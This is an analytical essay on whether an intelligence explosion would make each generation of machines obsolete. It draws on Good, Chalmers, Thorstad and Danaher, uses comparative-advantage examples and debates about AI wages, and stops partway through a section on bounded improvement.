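# Does an intelligence explosion make earlier machines obsolete? The argument and its premises

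## Where the argument comes from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which design still better ones, so that their abilities rise very fast. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking and later on early computers, gave the idea its best-known form in 1965. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

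The same reasoning seems to apply to the machines. If each machine designs a better one, then the machine that started the process is soon surpassed, and so is every machine after it. The obsolescence argument has a stronger conclusion, that once such a chain is running, each generation of machines becomes obsolete because of the generations it leads to. A generation is one step in the chain, a machine or set of machines that builds the next. Good came close to this conclusion but did not argue for it.

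### Good's three statements

In December 1958 Good gave a lecture at an IBM research laboratory, and IBM printed it the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, and about which features of the brain an engineer might usefully copy. Only in the closing paragraphs does Good argue that once a machine is good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can use it to design a better one. At that point, he thought, an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He left open whether this would bring a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

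Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size. If so, there would be only a short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He was picturing many good machines existing together rather than a single best machine that drives out the rest.

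The next version, Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in 1962 in a volume of scientific speculations that he helped to edit. Good argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and the equivalent of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". The explosion in this essay is in science, and Good explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science. He expected rapid monthly progress on pressing problems such as those in medicine, and thought that human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

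The essay also contains Good's clearest admission that the process might not start. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving people with machines that were extremely useful for retrieving information and translating languages but uninspired compared with gifted humans. Good considered one possible reason, that a brain with too many neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as some businesses and countries do. He found other explanations of the limits on human intelligence more acceptable and judged, without offering proof, that there was probably no ceiling. In a comment printed with the essay, an editor raised a separate doubt, that some scientific problems might hold up even a very capable machine for a very long time.

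*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The definition already contains the main step of this argument, because a machine that outdid people at everything except designing machines would not count as ultraintelligent. But it doesn't establish that anyone will manage to build such a machine, or that there will always be a better design to find.

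Good concluded from this, in his most quoted line, that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Inventing and building new machines would continue, but people would no longer have to do either.

B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since human brains were easier to produce by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. He took an existing estimate of the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world, at least 100,000 million pounds, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much, though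 he was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

His predicted dates were wrong. In the lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take roughly 13 to 30 years; in the 1962 essay he named 1978; and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. But his argument is about what would follow if such a machine existed, so the wrong dates don't affect it.

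### Overtaking people and overtaking machines

Good wrote in the introduction to his 1965 paper that "later machines will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines", and declined to guess what principles they would use. A few pages on, in a list of ethical problems, he asked whether an ultraintelligent machine should be dismantled "when it becomes obsolete". The word "when" suggests he took it for granted that even an ultraintelligent machine would eventually become obsolete, and he seems to have been interested in the moral question. In the same sentence he raised the possibility that a machine could feel pain, and he referred readers to his earlier essay on that subject. He did not say what would make the machine obsolete, for which tasks, or why its owners would want to dismantle it instead of leaving it running.

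Good argued that machines would overtake people, but he only touched on whether each generation of machines would also overtake the one before, and continue to do so. These two conclusions are easy to confuse. The claim about people is easier to support, because human ability stays roughly constant while machines improve, and a single machine that is far enough ahead is sufficient. The claim about machines has a standard that keeps rising, because every machine in the chain has to be displaced by a later one, including machines far more capable than the first machine.

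The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out the repeated step that the claim about machines requires. A machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. Chalmers then says that "by similar reasoning" the next machine can do the same. However, the second machine was designed by the first, so it must improve on what the first machine could design, whereas the first only had to improve on what people could design. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also treats the repetition as implicit in Good's text.

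Even Chalmers states his final conclusion by comparing machines with humans. He argues that there will be machines at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A series of ever better machines leads to them, and he does not need to settle what happens to the earlier ones.

Either conclusion can also hold in practice without the other. If the chain stops after three generations because neither people nor machines can find a better design, people have fallen far behind, but the third machine has no superior. If there is only ever one machine, which grows by acquiring new equipment, people also fall behind, but there is no older machine to discard. Good mentioned this possibility himself, as a way around the problem of a machine that refused to design its own replacement. In the 1962 essay he went further and imagined an American and a Russian machine deciding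 to connect themselves into one. An earlier machine could survive in that way as part of a later one. Machines can also overtake earlier machines without an intelligence explosion, if people design each new generation.

### How developers build an AI model today

Good imagined his machine as one large installation, an artificial neural network that could use a big conventional computer. In AI today, the word "machine" covers at least three things that can become outdated separately: a model, the chips that run it, and the product built around both.

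A model is a neural network, a large set of connected processing units arranged in layers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, such a model learns from examples rather than hand-written instructions. Each connection has a strength, or weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. The weights store what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model.

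The work begins with research, in which developers decide what to try, run experiments and interpret the results. They also collect training data and remove duplicates and harmful material. Pre-training comes next and takes the most computation. The model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and learns a broad base of information. Post-training then refines it for particular uses, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or correct answers to mathematical problems, which a program can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers alternating between these techniques and tests until the model meets their specifications. Good test results do not reliably predict how useful the model will be in real work.

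Before release, developers combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface, filters and access to the web. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system that contains several models. A company may keep the finished system for its own staff, sell access to it, or publish the weights for others to download. Developers can often keep a model current afterwards with small rounds of further training and links to databases of recent facts, without repeating the pre-training. This makes it harder to distinguish an improved old machine from a new one, and the obsolescence argument depends on that distinction.

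Chips do the calculations needed to train and run a model. Pre-training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model needs chips again every time someone uses it, and more of them if it works through many intermediate steps before answering. What a model learns is not built into the design of the chips, so the same processor can train a new model one month and run an old one the next. A model may therefore go out of use while the chips that trained it remain in use, or the chips may be retired while the model is still running on others.

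### What it means for one model to help build the next

In the obsolescence argument, the builder is the machine that does the designing, and the successor is the machine it designs. The design task is designing machines, including machines that are good at designing machines. Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for AI systems contributing to the building of better AI systems. Ord uses the phrase very broadly, to cover both a system that modifies its own files and one that builds an entirely new system, even if people still do nearly all the work or the gains soon fade. In this sense, recursive self-improvement is already happening, but we can infer little from that about whether an explosion will follow.

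A model can help build later models in several ways. Ord's examples include AI systems that found better methods for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, wrote code for new AI systems, and ran experiments to improve them. A model can also supply training material. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation needs an existing teacher and so cannot directly improve the most advanced models. A model may therefore help build a later model without helping to build a better one, which an intelligence explosion requires.

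*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the company's AI development into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. That figure measures volume, and Anthropic warns against treating lines of code as a measure of productivity. People still supplied most of the judgement about which problems to work on and which results to trust. Anthropic said that it had not built a system that could design and develop its own successor unaided, and that such a system was not inevitable.

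The builder in this arrangement is a company's staff together with its current models and chips, whereas Good's sentence about later machines describes a chain with no people in it. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark on the prospect that each version of Claude might be built by the previous one, with no human involved. As long as people help build the successor, its improvements are not due to the earlier model alone, and evidence about the joint effort is not automatically evidence about a machine working alone.

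### The kinds of evidence that bear on the question

Some of the dispute is about meaning. Conceptual analysis can establish what would make a machine obsolete, and which premises must hold for every generation in a chain to become obsolete. Mathematicians have also proved results about machines that construct other machines. These results can show what is possible or impossible under exact assumptions, but showing that real AI systems satisfy those assumptions takes a further argument.

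Other parts of the question require observation. Researchers can give AI systems pieces of the design task and measure how much they complete and how much human direction they need. They can also give earlier and later models the same problems and measure where the later ones do better, and by how much. To learn what users do once a better machine is available, they have to look at which older models and chips people keep paying for, and when and why their owners switch them off.

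## What it means for a machine to be obsolete relative to a task

People call a machine obsolete when a better one exists, when nobody uses it any more, or when it has no possible use left. A machine can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, so we need to know which one is meant before we can assess the obsolescence argument.

### Danaher's four forms of obsolescence

In *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, the philosopher John Danaher (2020) defines obsolescence as "the state of no longer being useful or used". Whether something is obsolete depends on the goal or standard used to judge its usefulness, and on what else is available. A thirty-year-old computer may still run its word processor well, but newer computers work better with current software and other devices. Digital machines replaced the "human computers" who did arithmetic for scientific and military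 research, even though these people were as skilled as before.

Danaher describes three ways a person can become obsolete at a task. Their abilities may decline, the standards may change, or rivals may improve. The obsolescence argument relies on rivals improving. A stored AI model does not get worse with age, since its weights stay the same, although the software around it may change.

He then draws two distinctions. Obsolescence is actual if the person cannot meet the standard, and perceived if people wrongly believe they cannot. It is narrow if it concerns a few activities, and general if it concerns a broad range of them, conceivably all. Combining these distinctions gives four forms. The human computers are a case of actual-narrow obsolescence. An older worker whom employers wrongly think incapable of a particular job is a case of perceived-narrow obsolescence. Perceived-general obsolescence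 occurs when a society wrongly assumes that old people have nothing to contribute. In actual-general obsolescence, a person is of no use for anything, or almost anything.

Danaher accepts the first three forms but doubts the fourth, because people keep finding new purposes to serve rather than working from a finite list, and because they value some activities for their own sake. For example, computers have long played better chess than any human, but human tournaments are still popular because the players and the audience care about the playing as well as the result.

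Danaher calls actual-general obsolescence "not a coherent concept" in the abstract of his article, but rates it "uncertain" in the article itself. He allows that an accident can leave someone unable to do anything, that a society devoted to paid work may fail to find new roles for people quickly enough, and that people can fall behind others even in activities they pursue for their own sake.

The cautious version is easier to defend. If there is no end to the activities people can take up, nobody can show that a person is useless for all of them by checking them one by one. But a person could still be useless for all of them without contradiction, just as a runner could enter any number of races and lose every one.

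Only part of the argument carries over to machines. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of uses either, and its users keep finding new ones, but a new use helps an old model only if the newer model is not also better suited to it. The point about activities that people value for their own sake carries over less well. In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, the economist Daniel Susskind lists reasons why people might want a human to do a task even when a machine gets better results. They may admire human achievement, want someone who can feel what they are feeling, or believe that only a person should pass sentence on another person. Few users have reasons like these for preferring an old machine to a new one. Exceptions include a collector who wants a working early computer and a researcher studying how one particular model behaves.

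For a machine, then, actual-general obsolescence is a coherent idea. Suppose a successor does everything the old machine does, in exactly the same way, on the same hardware and at half the cost, and nobody cares which machine did the work. The old machine is then obsolete for every task. Showing this for every task would be very hard in practice, so it is more useful to assess obsolescence one task at a time.

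Danaher also rejects the view that the value of a human life depends on whether the person is obsolete. The same caution applies to Good's question about dismantling an obsolete machine, because if the machine could feel pain, its obsolescence alone would not determine how its owners should treat it.

### Surpassed, displaced, and unable to add anything

One machine surpasses another at a task if it does the task better. A machine is displaced from a task if people stop using it for that task, for whatever reason. A machine is unable to add anything if including it would not improve the result, even if it were free to run. Economists have discussed these situations mostly for people and animals, and their examples show how one can occur without another.

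Susskind mentions robots that fold laundry more productively than people but are so expensive compared with a human cleaner that it makes sense to keep employing the cleaner. The robots have surpassed the cleaner at folding laundry without displacing the cleaner from that task.

Horses were displaced while they were still useful. The economist Noah Smith discusses them in his post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024; republished with clarifications in 2026). After motor vehicles arrived, horses could still pull things. But they needed stables on urban land and people to look after them, and both the land and the people's time had become more profitable in other uses. If keeping a horse had cost nothing, horses could have kept doing some of the pulling.

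Chess may be a case where the weaker party can add nothing. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team, and for a time optimists expected such a team to beat a computer playing alone. Susskind writes that it is no longer clear that the human brings anything to the team. If the human brings nothing, even one who played for free would not improve the moves. People still compete against each other at chess, but that is a different task from finding the best move.

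Displacement can also happen when nothing better has appeared. Danaher's older worker may lose a job to someone no more capable, and a company may withdraw a good AI model for legal or commercial reasons. So the fact that people have stopped using a machine does not by itself show that another machine has surpassed it.

### A definition that refers to a task

A machine is obsolete relative to a task if an informed user would no longer choose it for that task, given the alternatives, their costs and the resources available. By this definition, a human cleaner is not obsolete for folding laundry, even though a robot folds better. A horse can still pull a cart, but it is obsolete for most transport in cities.

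The definition refers to an informed user to exclude what Danaher calls perceived obsolescence. It concerns what such a user would choose, which may differ from what people do. A company may keep an obsolete machine because of a long contract, and a supplier may switch off a model that many customers would still choose, so records of use are only indirect evidence of obsolescence. The words "no longer" exclude machines that were never good at the task. Danaher is willing to call those obsolete too, but they have no bearing on whether successors make the machines that built them obsolete.

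Anyone who calls a machine obsolete should be able to say for which task, compared with which alternatives, at what expense and effort, and given which scarce resource. The description of the task has to include how good and how fast the work must be. Translating a menu well enough to order dinner is a different task from translating a contract well enough to sign it, and an old model may be good enough only for the menu. The alternatives have to be available to the user. If a developer keeps a better model for its own staff, the public model may be obsolete for the staff but not for anyone else. The comparison should include the price of running each machine, the trouble of switching, and the work of correcting mistakes.

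The scarce resource is whatever limits how much the user can get done, such as chips, electricity, money or staff time. It is the easiest of the four to overlook, and a change in it can change whether the earlier machine is obsolete, even if both machines stay the same.

### An example with two machines and two tasks

Suppose a machine called Old can, in an hour, either write 10 reports or do 20 checks. Its successor, New, can either write 100 reports or do 40 checks in the same time. The two machines' reports are equally good, and so are their checks. New is therefore ten times as fast as Old at writing reports and twice as fast at doing checks.

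Whether Old is obsolete depends on how many reports go unwritten for each check. The table gives this number for three hardware arrangements, assuming there is plenty of both writing and checking to do.

| Hardware | Reports given up per check by Old | Reports given up per check by New | Best machine for checks | Best machine for reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each machine has its own, which the other cannot use | 0.5 | 2.5 | Old | New |
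| Both run on the same chips, one chip each | 5 | 2.5 | New | New |
| Both run on the same chips, one for Old and four for New | 1.25 | 2.5 | Old | New |

In the first arrangement, Old can produce either 20 checks or 10 reports in an hour, so it gives up half a report for each check. New gives up 100 reports to do 40 checks, or 2.5 reports per check. Old therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in checks. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task when it gives up the least other output to do it, even if another producer does every task better.

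Suppose the owner has one of each machine, needs 20 checks an hour, and wants as many reports as possible. With Old switched off, New spends half of each hour on the checks and writes 50 reports in the other half. If Old does the checks, New can write for the whole hour and produce 100 reports. Old therefore adds 50 reports an hour, and an informed owner will keep it running as long as it costs less than those reports are worth. If Old wrote the reports and New did the checks, the total would be only 60 reports, because New would still spend half of each hour on checks.

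This result depends on how much work there is. If the owner needs only 10 checks an hour, Old finishes them in half an hour and can write five reports in the time left, so it may not be obsolete for reports either. Old's best task can also change. Suppose a third machine replaces New and can write 1,000 reports or do 4,000 checks in an hour. This machine gives up a quarter of a report per check, less than Old does, so Old's comparative advantage is now in writing reports.

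In the second arrangement, the owner has a chip that can run either machine. Running Old on it for an hour produces the 20 checks and no reports. Running New produces the 20 checks in the first half hour and 50 reports in the second. Buying more chips does not help Old, because New would produce more on those too. Running New for the hour that Old takes to do 20 checks would produce 100 reports, so each check by Old means giving up five reports, rather than the half a report Old could have written in that time. New displaces Old from both tasks, so Old is obsolete for both.

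In the third arrangement, the machines again share chips, but each copy of New needs four chips, while each copy of Old needs one. In an hour, a copy of New can write 100 reports or do 40 checks, and a copy of Old can do 20 checks. Suppose the owner has eight chips and needs 80 checks an hour. Two copies of New would spend the whole hour on the checks and write no reports. Four copies of Old and one copy of New would use the same eight chips to do the 80 checks and write 100 reports. Old is not obsolete for checks, even though a copy of New does them twice as fast, because Old does twice as many per chip.

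Which machine is better for each task depends on how many chips New needs, so an owner can't decide by comparing only what each machine does in an hour. Below two chips, New is better for both tasks. Between two and ten, New should write the reports and Old should do the checks. Above ten, Old is better for both, because New writes fewer than ten reports an hour per chip.

However, speed can matter in its own right. New finishes a check in a minute and a half, while Old takes three minutes. If a customer needs each check within two minutes, Old cannot do that task, however few chips it uses.

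### Ricardo's condition

The economist David Ricardo set out the idea of comparative advantage in 1817 to explain foreign trade. In his example, Portugal is better than England at producing both wine and cloth, but both countries gain if England makes cloth and trades it for Portuguese wine. This depends on English capital and labour staying in England. In a passage reprinted by the Mises Institute, Ricardo wrote that if they could move to Portugal, it would be better for English capitalists, and for consumers in both countries, to make both goods there. He thought they stayed because owners worry about capital outside their immediate control and people do not like to leave the country of their birth.

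A chip, by contrast, can run either model, so the second arrangement in the example resembles Ricardo's case of capital that is free to move to Portugal. In the third arrangement, Old keeps some work, but only because it does more checks per chip than its successor. Comparative advantage therefore does little to keep software in use when it competes with its successor for the same chips.

A machine with dedicated hardware is better protected from obsolescence, because switching it off would not free any hardware its successor could use. But it still needs electricity, space and maintenance, which its successor may need too. If a data centre has no spare electricity, an old chip competes with a new one for power, much as horses competed for urban land. The owner should then compare what the two chips produce per unit of electricity, just as the example compares output per chip.

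### How far comparative advantage protects people

People are in a better position than old software, because a human brain cannot run an AI model. Smith bases his argument in Noahpinion on this difference. In his example, an AI can use a fixed amount of computing power to produce either $1,000 of value in an hour's medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same appointment. It is still best for the human to see the patient, because the AI can then do the engineering, for a total of $2,200.

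The conclusion reverses if we replace the human doctor with an older AI model that needs the same computing power. Nobody would run the older model for a $200 appointment, because that computing power could produce $2,000 of engineering instead.

Smith claims that comparative advantage can secure good jobs for people if something, such as the supply of computing power, limits the amount of AI without also limiting people, but he does not think it guarantees them. The Harvard economist David Deming is more confident. On a podcast in the summer of 2026, he argued that even superintelligence would not end human work. He named Tom Cunningham, who studies economics and AI at the evaluation organisation METR, as his "friendly adversary" on whether comparative advantage would survive AI that was free and could be copied without limit.

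The disagreement is partly about whether computing power will stay scarce. Smith argues that comparative advantage would still matter however much computing power there was, because more AI would make society richer, a richer society would spend more, and that spending would raise the value of AI's best uses. It would therefore always be wasteful to use AI for its least valuable ones.

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) presents a model in which a solved problem is worth 1 and an AI system working alone solves a fraction z of the problems it attempts. Turning a messy need into a task the AI can attempt costs C, which includes specifying the job, supplying the data and checking the result. If C is less than z, businesses keep creating tasks until computing power is scarce, and a unit of it earns z − C. For instance, if z is 0.8 and C is 0.3, a unit earns 0.5. If C is instead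 0.9, creating new tasks is unprofitable, so once there is more computing power than the existing tasks can use, some of it sits idle and its price falls to zero.

Using an otherwise idle AI system takes it away from no other work, so comparative advantage no longer helps the people competing with it. In Garicano's model, everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed. But this also requires the AI to work without human involvement. If every task still needs a person, human time becomes the scarce resource and all the income goes to workers. Likewise, in the example of Old and New, if New has nothing else to do and costs no more to run, it can do the checks without producing fewer reports, and Old is no longer needed even if it has its own hardware.

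Economists also disagree about pay. Susskind accepts that some tasks would remain for people even if machines were better at all of them. But he points out that this doesn't determine their wages, and in his own models wages can fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. Anton Korinek, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), does not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do, to eventually benefit workers as the Industrial Revolution did. Smith recommends a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages fall sharply, but not to zero, when machines take over the last task.

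Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a result that seems to contradict Ricardo. AI systems eventually take on all the kinds of work that must expand for the economy to grow, instead of leaving some of them to people. The number of people is fixed, so if only people did some of this work, it would hold back the rest of the economy. People may still do some of it alongside the AI systems, and their wage is then the value of the computing power they save. Restrepo concludes that AGI "does not render human skills obsolete; it revalues them".

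The same thing happens in the first arrangement of the example. If the owner needs far more checks than Old can do, New has to do some as well. Each check Old does then lets New write 2.5 more reports, and an hour of Old's work is worth 50 reports. It is still worth 50 if the owner has a thousand copies of New, but those copies could write 100,000 reports in that hour, so Old's contribution is about 0.05% of the total. In Restrepo's model, workers' share of all income likewise falls towards zero, although total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level.

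Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so the wider economy must pay them at least as much. He acknowledges that this guarantee fails if people and AI systems need the same limited resources, because the zone would then have to outbid the AI economy for those resources. He expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy, which would reduce the problem.

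Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects these shared resources to determine the outcome in the long run. He starts from a standard formula for output, Y = A·L^a·K^b, where L is labour, K is capital, A is the level of technology, and a and b are positive numbers that add up to at most 1. The wage is the output that one more worker adds, a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b, and it falls as L grows. AGI that can replace any worker counts as extra labour. If a is 0.6 and AGI increases the labour supply tenfold with everything else unchanged, wages fall to about 40% of their earlier level.

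Other factors would also change, and Barnett thinks better technology and more capital could keep wages up for many years. But investment cannot create more land, and he expects technological progress to slow eventually as it approaches physical limits. His personal guess, which does not come from the formula, is that wages have roughly a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100 years.

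Barnett, Restrepo and Smith disagree more about how scarce land and energy will be than about comparative advantage. None of them thinks comparative advantage is enough to protect people's wages if AI systems can outbid people for what they need to live. Smith is concerned enough about this to favour legal limits on the land and energy that data centres can use.

Low pay is much closer to obsolescence for a machine than for a person, since people, as Barnett notes, could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. An informed owner will switch Old off once the 50 reports it adds in an hour are worth less than its electricity and upkeep. An old model on shared chips must cover its running costs and also do work worth more than whatever its successor could do on the same chips.

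## The argument step by step and the premises it depends on

The obsolescence argument combines a claim about designing machines with a claim about using them. Good and Chalmers each supplied parts of it, but neither stated it in full. The numbered version below is a new reconstruction.

1. Some machine surpasses its builders at the design task.
2. Any machine that surpasses its builders at the design task can build, and does build, a machine that surpasses it at the design task.
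3. So every generation from then on has a successor that surpasses it at the design task.
4. A machine that surpasses another at the design task also surpasses it at every other task.
5. If one machine surpasses another at a task, the other is no longer worth using for that task.
6. So every generation becomes obsolete for every task.

Steps 3 and 6 are conclusions, and the other four are premises. Step 3 follows because premise 2 applies again to each new machine. Each successor has also surpassed its builder, so it builds a better machine in turn. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The rest of this discussion of premise 2 is about whether a machine could build its own replacement, which is a separate question from whether it would.

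### What "even better machines" has to mean

Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines", but he didn't say what they would be better than. Because the machine outdoes people at design, the machines it designs should be better than the ones people would design, but they may still be worse than the machine itself. Suppose people score 10 for design ability. They usually produce machines that score 12, but once, after a lucky discovery, they produce one that scores 15. With the budget of a typical project, that machine produces machines that score 14. These are better than people's usual machines but worse than their designer, and if the designer never does better, the chain of improvements ends there.

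Chalmers avoids this problem by comparing the best machines that each designer is able to design. People were able to design the machine that scores 15, so a machine that is a better designer than they are must be able to design a better one.

The same reasoning works for later machines if a better designer can always design a better machine than a worse designer can. Let f(a) be the highest design ability that a designer of ability a can give to a machine. If a designer of ability a builds a machine of ability m, then m is at most f(a). If m is greater than a, then f(m) is greater than f(a), and therefore greater than m.

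This makes premise 2 more plausible but also weaker in practice. A designer may need luck, decades of work or an enormous budget to produce the best design it is capable of, so a machine could be capable of building a better successor without ever building one.

Good and Chalmers compare the machine with the cleverest individual person, but large organisations design machines, with help from earlier machines. A machine could be better at design than every individual engineer and still be worse at it than the company that built it, which is why premise 1 refers to the machine's builders.

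Running many copies of the machine might make up the difference, if copies contribute as new staff do. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini assume that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to computing power. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that identical copies would not bring the new ideas and backgrounds that new colleagues do. Kirk-Giannini replied that if a company could duplicate a talented researcher, Ava, the copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that hired the same number of engineers would have to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to suffer from groupthink.

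### Chalmers's argument for the chain

Chalmers's argument has three premises. The first is that there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human, within centuries. The second is that if there is AI, then within decades there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that if there is AI+, then within decades there will be AI++, or superintelligence. Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a lack of motivation.

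Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He expects programming and machine learning to be extendible. Brain emulation (simulating a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour) may not be extendible, because beyond a certain point a more exact simulation is no more intelligent.

The step from AI+ to superintelligence is closest to premise 2. Chalmers labels the first AI+ as AI₁ and its creator as AI₀, and uses δ for the difference in their intelligence. Each later system must be more intelligent than its creator by at least δ. To support this, he relies on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

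If δ is a ratio of 1.1, for instance, the systems have intelligence 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.331 and so on, and after 49 generations intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only within one class of systems, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the argument is unsound because a series of increases, each much smaller than the one before, approaches a limit. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers pointed out that his definitions rule out such a series by requiring every gain to be at least δ. This answers the objection to his logic but makes the premise harder to defend, because there must now always be a next system with a gain of at least δ. Chalmers accepted that his argument's success may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that no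 commentator had focused on it.

In the same reply he reported a parody that a teacher had suggested to him. A "superteacher" surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Few people would believe this, partly because the pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish an explosion. The argument also depends on the premises that better designs exist and that better designers can find them.

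### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by arguing that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems relatively small, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that the thesis held then and still doubt that it would hold through a long chain of successive machines.

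Thorstad also thinks that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design. In Thorstad's view, many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design computers. Chalmers's argument allows him to restate the example using only design ability, but Thorstad replies that it isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any design ability. This is a serious problem for the example, because a chain can continue only if each builder passes on the ability to design.

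Thorstad also has more general reasons to expect progress to slow down. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples from AI, such as removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data, each of which researchers can discover only once.

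A single bottleneck can also limit the whole process. If engineers can't speed up one-tenth of an algorithm, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest. Thorstad adds that energy, materials and the laws of physics limit growth, and that large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance. He thinks the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen needs very strong evidence, because it requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

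Rapid growth often does not last. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026, whereas a 2019 United Nations projection has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. In an online discussion, Thorstad compared a short-lived acceleration in AI to population growth between 1800 and 2000, impressive but hardly a complete break with the past. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) agrees that sustained acceleration of this kind is a strong assumption, and notes that growth in finite natural systems typically follows an S-shaped curve.

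Defenders have answered some of these objections. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that training runs and experiments need not remain a bottleneck, because better algorithms have already made both more efficient. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes the bottleneck is fixed, but it relies on extending a past trend, which Thorstad criticised Chalmers for doing.

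Progress can also speed up as problems get harder if the number of AI researchers grows quickly enough to compensate. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, progress accelerates only if the returns to research exceed a threshold. Davidson and Kirk-Giannini discuss evidence that strong growth is plausible. They also distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend but nearly as worrying for AI safety.

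Premise 2 could rest on an even weaker claim, that each machine is at least slightly better at design than its builder, however long the improvement takes. If ideas become harder to find, the next machine may arrive later or improve by less, but it still surpasses its builder. Most of Thorstad's objections are therefore objections to an explosion, not to a chain of better machines. The exception is a hard limit beyond which no better design exists.

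### Always surpassed but never far behind

Small improvements can continue forever without adding up to a large one. Suppose a designer of ability a can design a machine of ability 1 + a/2, but no better. A better designer can then always design a better machine, as premise 2 requires. If people have ability 1, their first machine has ability 1.5, the next 1.75, the next 1.875, and so on. Each machine halves the remaining distance to 2, but none reaches it.

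| Designer | Ability | Gain over its builder | Score on the scale 1/(2 − ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | – | 1 |
| First machine | 1.5 | 50% | 2 |
| Second machine | 1.75 | 17% | 4 |
| Third machine | 1.875 | 7% | 8 |
| Tenth machine | 1.999 | 0.05% | 1,024 |

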